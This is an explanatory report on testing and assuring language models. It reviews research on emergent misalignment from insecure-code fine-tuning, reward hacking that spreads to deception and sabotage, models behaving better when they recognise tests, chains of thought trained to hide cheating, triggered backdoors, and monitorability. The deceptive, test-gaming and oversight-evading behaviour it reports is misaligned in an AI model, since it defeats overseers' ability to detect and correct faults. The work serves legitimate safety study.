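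Such a limited change may be easy to undo. In an earlier study, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could make models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also describes earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened refusals. Qi and colleagues made safety training more durable by extending its effect further into the reply and by limiting how much later fine-tuning could change the opening tokens. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records should therefore test refusals again, even if the records contain nothing harmful.

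### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful advice, praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment.

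On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after the same training, while weaker models almost never did. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal the problem, so these percentages don't estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. This would fit the way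 a base model infers what kind of author wrote a text, since someone who hides security flaws is likely to behave badly in other ways too.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on number sequences that often contained numbers such as 666, generated by a model that the researchers had told to be evil. The effect was strongest when the test questions resembled the training prompts. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that misalignment could still pass from one model to another through number sequences after researchers had removed 34 numbers with negative associations. People inspecting the training data may therefore miss the problem.

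*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to erode. But the base model answered everything with code, so misaligned answers were hard to distinguish from insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes another explanation, in which different kinds of harmful training lead to a similar internal representation of general misalignment. Learning general misalignment fits the training data with a lower loss and is more stable than learning misalignment only on the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* considers the cause unresolved, partly because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data. It also reports that training on insecure code tends to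 produce control-seeking and invasions of privacy, while training on bad advice produces directly harmful recommendations.

Stopping fine-tuning early does not look like a reliable way to prevent broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues tracked a Qwen model during fine-tuning and found no simple point at which it had learned the task without also becoming misaligned. Retraining seems more promising. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI largely realigned a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

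Reward hacking can have similar effects. As Thaman notes, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid found that a model that learned to exploit its coding tests could also become deceptive and engage in sabotage. They greatly reduced this other misbehavior by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code did little broader damage when the user in the training examples had asked for that code.

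### Improvements, and evidence that expires

Post-training has also reduced several faults. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, InstructGPT invented information missing from a supplied text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic replies. After post-training, all three models that Yang and colleagues studied were less likely to abandon a right answer when challenged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero suggests that post-training can also suppress reward hacking, although Thaman found that models with rates near zero exploited more shortcuts when the tasks became harder.

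A model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. In Yang and colleagues' models, post-training made one kind of sycophancy less common and two others more common. The October 2026 update meant to make the free version of ChatGPT less flattering came with more factual errors. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that has improved in one respect is at least as good as before in others.

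Test results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025, and says each involved new post-training. A customer could ask its supplier to keep the old version available until it has tested the new one.

Those tests should cover more than the behaviour the developers meant to change. A test confined to programming would have missed the harmful advice that followed the insecure-code training. Even a broad test can miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained some models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so an evaluator who never included the trigger would have missed the fault.

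## What testing can show about a language model

A test of ordinary software usually needs only one run, because the same input gives the same output. With a language model, one success shows only that the model can succeed, so a tester has to repeat the task to learn how often it does. Rabanser and colleagues point out that benchmarks for agents still tend to report one accuracy figure from one run.

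### Why identical prompts can get different answers

Most of the variation comes from drawing tokens at random, which a temperature of zero prevents. The rest comes from rounding. Computers store each of a model's values to a limited number of digits, so the order in which values are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

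*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces variation in a model's output for the same input to a different cause from a common explanation, which is that graphics processors run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same result every time, and ordinary text generation has no step that depends on which calculation finishes first.

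The order changes because a server processes requests from many users together as a batch, and its software chooses the fastest way to do the sums for a batch of that size. In a large batch, each processor core can add up a whole row of numbers alone. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and then adds their partial totals. The same prompt can therefore get different rounding at busy and quiet times, although the server would give identical output if it received the same set of requests again.

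To measure how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary, Thinking Machines asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Replies can keep diverging after a split like this.

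The fix is to do every sum in the same order whatever the batch size. For self-attention, the software cuts the stored keys and values into pieces of a fixed size instead of dividing them evenly among the available cores. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds without the fix and 42 with it, down from 55 before the engineers improved the attention routine. An auditor who needs to reproduce a result may accept that delay, and DeepSeek-AI has also made the results of its V4 models independent of batch size.

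A deterministic model can still be wrong. If it had learned the wrong birthplace for Feynman, it would give that answer 1,000 times out of 1,000. The two versions of his birthplace, although different, were both true, because Queens is part of New York City. A tester learns no more from running one prompt 1,000 times on a deterministic model than from running it once. Determinism also only guarantees the same reply to identical prompts, so adding a comma may still change the reply.

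### Fifteen models under repeated testing

Rabanser and colleagues measured their four dimensions of reliability on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, with a simulated customer, a database and policy rules.

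Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, they made tools fail, or renamed fields and changed date formats in the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

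| Measure | Result in newer models |
|---|---|
| Calibration | noticeably better, especially in Claude models |
| Rule violations | much rarer; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |
| Accuracy after paraphrasing | modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Accuracy after tool faults or format changes | close to the maximum in most models, old and new |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | still low, with little improvement |
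| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | better on τ-bench, but no better on GAIA and sometimes worse |

Accuracy rose steadily over these two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

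Some of the improvements started from a low base. All the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence scores improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did somewhat better. An airline that wanted to send doubtful cases to its staff would get little help from the other models' confidence scores.

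On a task with a 90% success rate, the consistency score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table assumes the same success rate on every task.

| Success rate | Consistency | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate, which tends to be too high. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on every task would average 0.71 over five runs, and one that succeeds half the time would average 0.20 instead of zero.

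Prompt sensitivity, or how much results depend on wording, was higher on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools leave few ways to carry out a request, so a slight misreading has little effect, while on the open web it can lead to an entirely different search. Layout can also affect results. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts with worked examples, such as spacing and separators, and the accuracy of Meta's Llama-2-13B differed by up to 76 points.

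The tests were not always as strict as they sound. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail, but in their published outline the software retries each failed call up to three times, so the agent would have to handle an error in only about 2% of calls. This may help explain the high scores for handling faults. Paraphrases can also change a task's difficulty. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and the paraphrase names Paris.

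Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, one set of supporting software for each, and a language model as the judge of safety. They also say that the choice of measures is subjective and that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the most accurate settings. Users cannot change the temperature of reasoning models, so these models ran at their defaults, which may have hidden some improvement in consistency. Readers found an error in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so figures from that version need checking.

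### Would more capable models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues grant that separate measures of reliability would be redundant for a model that never failed. They expect that models will not reach that point, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

By the consistency formula, greater capability can make an agent more or less consistent on a task. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% raises consistency from 0.64 to 0.96, so greater capability does bring reliability when the success rate is already high. But raising the rate from 10% to 50% lowers consistency from 0.64 to zero, because the agent used to fail nearly every time and now fails half the time. Every new model brings some tasks into this middle range, and users are likely to try it on those tasks.

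METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This does not contradict the results on consistency, because an agent can recover from more of its errors during a long task and still succeed on one run and fail on the next.

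### How the required success rate changes the verdict

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure task length. METR first finds out how long each task takes a human expert. An agent then makes six attempts at every task, most of them in programming, machine learning or computer security. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

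Here t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is 50%. A time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put this model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. These two figures imply that b is about 0.58, which lets anyone extend the curve:

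| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last two rows reflect the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

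A 50% success rate may be enough for a programmer who checks everything an agent writes, but not for a company whose agent issues refunds unattended. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies to such concerns that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the horizons for higher success rates will reach the same lengths later. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would take about two years to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or less if progress has accelerated.

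The 50% figure also combines failures on tasks the model always fails with failures on tasks it sometimes completes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its consistency on these tasks would be at least 0.67 under Rabanser and colleagues' formula.

METR's tasks are too easy to measure the newest models precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates within the range of the tasks have been more stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most results fell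 within the earlier confidence intervals.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system passes every trial. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. An agent that passed all 26 τ-bench tasks in Rabanser and colleagues' study could still have a failure rate of 11% on tasks of that kind.

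Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for life-critical software. Taking a vote among several independently written programs does not solve the problem, because testing cannot show that the programs fail independently either. The same doubt applies to a vote among language models trained on much of the same text.

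Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about one half. Confidence that it will run for much longer without failing has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

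Most uses of language models don't need failure rates as low as aviation's, and a model can attempt many tasks in the time an aircraft takes to make one flight. With enough computers, a developer could run three million trials and, if none failed, put the failure rate below one in a million. But that limit holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model may miss every failure of one kind, however many trials the developer runs.

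The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. Running the same 26 tasks five times gives 130 trials, but they may not be independent, because an agent that misapplies a refund policy may fail the same task every time. The repeats show how consistent the agent is on these tasks but reveal little about its performance on others.

### Whether the trials resemble real use

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the engineering definition of reliability. It defines a model's reliability as the probability that the model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile (the mix of tasks users bring). A model that fails on 1% of tasks has a 61% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure.

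The mix of tasks a model is given can affect its failure rate more than the choice of model does. Suppose an airline's assistant fails on 1% of booking questions and 20% of refund disputes. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 10.5%. If 95% of customers ask about bookings and the rest dispute refunds, the actual rate is about 2%. If the airline uses the assistant only for refund disputes, the rate is 20%. A benchmark score is a sound estimate of the failure rate in use only if the benchmark has the same mix of tasks.

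Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also let an assessor combine test results with prior beliefs, and they calculate the range of estimates that different prior beliefs would give. After 100 trials without a failure, someone whose prior belief is equivalent to 100 earlier trials with one failure would estimate a failure rate of 0.5%, while someone who had counted ten failures in those earlier trials would estimate 5%. When the range is this wide, there is too little evidence to settle the failure rate. Their method assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of the last one. They say that agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools need a different statistical model.

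Test tasks can differ greatly from real work, as METR's do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences: software can score every task automatically, agents don't have to deal with other agents, few tasks limit resources, and few penalize a single mistake. In a workplace, goals also change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that this lowers success rates a great deal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own staff's use of agents. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.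 Part of the gap comes from how people timed the tasks. METR's experts were new to each task, and someone who knows the field well might be up to ten times as fast. Even with that correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times as long as Naam's.

### Faulty and leaked benchmarks

Even a well-chosen task is useless if its answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. They found that removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and especially improved calibration. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong.

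SWE-bench Verified was one of the main tests of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and an answer counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the problems in 2024. In February 2026, it published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it as flawed in September.

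Bad tests lower the score of a model that writes correct code, while leaked problems raise the score of a model that remembers the expected solution. Remembering the solution can also help a model pass a bad test, because the model may reproduce a required detail that is missing from the problem description. The last few points of improvement on a benchmark with both faults may therefore come from memorisation.

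Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, for example with different names, formats and faults. An agent could not look up the answers online, and a tester could measure how performance changes with the conditions. Generated tasks still need correct answers, so this works best where software can calculate them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Next-token prediction rewards a model for picking up clues about where a text comes from, so this ability is unsurprising and does not imply a plan to deceive.

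Recognising that it is being tested can affect how a language model behaves. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's chain of thought often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers varied how often it did so and found that awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

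Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.1% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate would be 0.29%, about a seventh of the real one. Running more trials would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations and records. They can also compare test results with the model's behaviour after release, but that comes too late to prevent failures that can't be undone.

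### A test that stopped a release

Tests can still give developers good reason not to release a model. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do. OpenAI has not published enough about the Astra tests for outsiders to judge how serious the failures were.

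Failures are more informative than passes when a developer needs a very low failure rate. A single genuine failure in 100 trials shows with 95% confidence that the rate is above about one in 2,000, which rules out a claim of one in a million. Passing all 100 trials would show only that the rate is below 3%. Whether the model knows it is being tested also usually matters less when it fails, since a model that breaks rules when it may be observed is unlikely to follow them better elsewhere.

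A test is less informative when developers keep retraining a model until it passes. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 3%, each has about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure, but the chance that at least one will is 62%. A developer that retrains a rejected model therefore needs new test cases for the next version, including some that nobody used to choose or train it.

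## What inspection, proof and outside checks can show

Tests can't establish very low failure rates, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Stronger assurance therefore requires other evidence, which could come from the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, a mathematical proof, or separate software that checks an output before anyone acts on it.

### Inspecting the model's internal activity

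Each attribution graph covers one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which is easier to apply widely. It lists the words that a vector inside the model tends to lead to.

For a vector h in the residual stream, the researchers calculate how a small change in each entry would alter the model's final vectors at that position and all later ones. They average these slopes over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. The readout is

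lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector and W_U contains the output vectors that the model normally uses to score the next token. Suppose that, on average, raising the first entry of h by 1 raises the score of "bug" by 3, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 1. Ignoring the rescaling, the vector (2, 1) gives "bug" a score of 7. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is generally ready to say when it has this vector, whether or not it says so this time.

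The top words often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading and a prompt injection in some search results. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing the vectors for such words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. This gives testers a partial remedy for models that detect tests, but suppressing some of a model's activity makes it somewhat different from the model that customers will use.

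Another experiment gives good evidence that these vectors affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Suppressing the corresponding vectors removed most of the improvement.

A readout with no worrying words is much weaker evidence. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that the vocabulary expresses as a single token. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the human brain, where most activity is invisible to the person. When the researchers suppressed the part the lens can read, the model had trouble with complex reasoning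 but still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences.

Finding one mechanism also doesn't rule out others. Suppose two routes through a network lead to the same harmful action and either is enough to cause it. An inspector who finds one and switches it off will see no change, and may wrongly conclude that it played no part. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two such routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". Most of the models Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied kept much of their grammar after losing the units most associated with it. A route may also be active only on prompts the inspector never tried. To show that a model has no harmful mechanism, researchers would need an account of everything that can influence its output, and no current method provides one.

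Outsiders can use the lens only on models whose weights they have. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but an independent inspector of Claude would need Anthropic's cooperation.

### Reading the written reasoning

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a vector, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how completely it reflects the model's reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in its chain of thought. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

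Researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

A model can copy an answer from a hint in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything down, but it needs written steps to carry intermediate results through a long calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that it is much harder for models to evade a monitor when a task requires written reasoning. The hint experiments therefore provide less evidence about long plans than about shortcuts.

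The absence of cheating in a model's chain of thought is stronger evidence that the model didn't cheat if its reasoning usually reveals cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, its reasoning reveals this in a quarter of those cases, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If a chain of thought shows no sign of cheating, there is still a 7.7% chance that the model cheated. If the reasoning revealed 95% of the cheating, that chance would fall to 0.6%.

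Training can make this evidence less reliable. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI now recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

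OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In September 2026 the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, mostly in adversarial tests designed to make monitoring fail. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's broader finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Written reasoning may therefore be least dependable in the most capable models, which also need monitoring most.

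### Why there is little to prove about a good answer

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. "The refund must not exceed the fare paid" is a suitable specification because software can decide whether any given refund meets it. "Answer helpfully and truthfully" is unsuitable because a proof would need a rule that sorts every possible reply into acceptable or unacceptable. That rule would have to include the relevant facts about the world and what each user needs.

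In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) separates claims about the world from claims about a calculation. Software can prove that the supported claims in a legal brief make up exactly 82.3% of the total by weight, but not that the brief is legally sound. The proof covers only the arithmetic done after a language model has judged which documents support which claims, so even the 82.3% depends on that judgement.

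An exact specification would still leave a vast number of inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model must try every input in the worst case. To avoid this, it needs a compact description of the allowed inputs and a way to reason about many of them together.

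Verifiers for small neural networks track a range of possible values for every number in the network. These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, subtracting its range from itself gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. This excess width can build up from layer to layer until the result is useless. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Lumos* that such methods don't scale to modern language models and lose too much precision. The methods also need access to the model's parameters.

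### What recent verifiers can bound

A more modest approach is to fix one prompt and one exact property, then bound the probability that the reply has that property. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this by building a tree of possible replies. At each step, the software takes the most probable reply it has not yet resolved. If the reply is unfinished, the software runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, a fixed checker passes or fails it. At any moment:

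lower bound = total probability of the replies that passed

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the replies that failed

Suppose a developer requires at least a 90% probability that a reply to a prompt reveals no private e-mail address. So far, replies with a total probability of 70% have passed and replies with a total probability of 12% have failed, which leaves 18% unresolved. The probability of a safe reply is therefore between 70% and 88%, so the prompt has already failed the requirement. This conclusion has no sampling error, unlike an estimate from a sample of replies.

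Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would produce private data, insecure code or toxic text. With the same computing budget, their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that samples replies. They also applied it to a random sample of prompts that surrounded a request with adversarial instructions. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

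Proving a prompt safe is much harder when replies are long. If each token of a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The software would have to find more than a billion such replies safe to raise the lower bound on the probability of a safe reply to 90%. The bounds also depend on the checker's accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. Their method therefore accepts any deterministic checker, including a trained classifier, but the guarantee doesn't cover any kind of harm that the classifier misses.

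Lumos is a programming language for describing families of prompts. A tester writes a program that generates random prompts, for example about driving in different weather, and the software estimates how often the model responds acceptably. With 95% confidence, Alibaba's Qwen-3 model with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24% chance of revealing private e-mail information under one family of adversarial prompts. Qwen-VL, which also takes images, gave safe responses at most 10% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain. Like other test results, these statistical certificates apply only to the mix of prompts the program generates.

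Agarwal and colleagues try to translate the model into a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse because computer scientists already have methods for checking and comparing such machines. A weighted automaton moves between a fixed number of states as it processes a text, with a weight on each move. The translation first rewrites self-attention as a recurrent network and then approximates that network with an automaton. It covers a transformer with one layer and no feed-forward step. The printed formulas divide by the softmax total twice, which seems to be a mistake but looks easy to correct.

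Size is a more serious obstacle, because the procedure builds a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, texts of up to two tokens need more than 10 billion rows. This work could be a foundation for later methods, but it does not yet verify any commercial model.

### Separating proposals from decisions

Since proofs about the model itself establish so little, designers can have the model propose answers and use other software to accept or reject them. Even if the model is creative and unreliable, the checker can be small enough for engineers to specify and test fully. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

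*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) tested this arrangement in five fields: drone rotors, DNA, astrophysics, electrical filters and drug formulation. The model proposes a design, and a program containing the standard equations either certifies the design or reports which law it breaks and by how much. The model can then try again. Each field had ten feasible goals and five impossible ones.

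A checker with correct equations can still certify an answer to the wrong problem. In one test, a model had to verify that two orbiting bodies of 36 and 29 solar masses had a chirp mass, a particular combination of the two masses, of 50 solar masses. The true value is 28.1. When the model supplied the masses to the checker, it could substitute a pair that did give 50 and receive a certificate for a different system.

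To prevent this, Vyas and Stoev had the checker take the fixed masses from the goal and calculate the chirp mass itself, so the model could no longer supply these values. The table shows how often each kind of checker certified an impossible goal.

| Source of the checked quantity | Trials | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Model, three astrophysics goals | 45 | 19 |
| Model, all five fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 2 |
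| Model, all five fields, Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 1 |
| Checker, from fixed inputs | 80 | 0 |

The astrophysics figure overstates how common the problem is, because the researchers chose goals where substitution was easy. Alone, 80 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 4%. The design is a stronger argument, because it gives the model no way to write the value in question. The trials, some of which included a deliberate fault in the surrounding software, check that the program follows this design.

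The model still affects how useful the system is. Gemini produced certified designs for 44 of the 50 feasible goals, compared with 26 valid designs without the checker. Llama managed only 33, mainly because it often described the right correction without submitting a new design. A verdict of "impossible" is less trustworthy than a certificate. The system gives this verdict after several different attempts fail for the same reason, which doesn't prove that no design exists. Gemini wrongly gave it for one feasible goal.

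Vyas and Stoev, both of Heysuvi Labs, were testing their own system. They say its guarantee covers the equations, not physical reality. A drug particle can satisfy the standard theory of how particles clump together and still fail in a laboratory where other forces matter. For two kinds of problem with a simple formula, an ordinary program found every design they asked for without a language model, so the model is most useful where no such program exists.

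### Choosing the right check

Someone still has to decide what the checker should check. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that how much a pass means depends on where this specification comes from. If the model under test writes the specification, a pass guarantees very little, even when a formal proof system does the checking. A second language model is not an independent source either, because it may make the same mistakes.

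Yin also distinguishes checking the answers a model gives from checking that it has given them all. Suppose a model is asked to solve x² = 3x and answers x = 3. Substituting 3 into the equation confirms the answer but does not reveal that x = 0 is also a solution. Algebra software can find both. For a medical diagnosis, no program can list every possible explanation of the symptoms, so checking the proposed diagnosis can't show that nothing is missing.

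Checks on an agent's actions can be incomplete in the same way. Koomullil built a gate that allows an action on a computer's files only if the action meets stated conditions. The gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden command patterns, but his target was 95%. It blocked no legitimate deletions. The gate enforced its conditions correctly, but they did not cover all the unsafe actions. He could tell from its log which conditions needed extending.

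Some systems, such as drones and self-driving vehicles, have to keep operating after a check fails. For these, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends an established design called Simplex. A learned controller normally operates the vehicle while a monitor watches for unsafe conditions. If the monitor detects one, a simpler, formally verified controller takes over, perhaps to land a drone.

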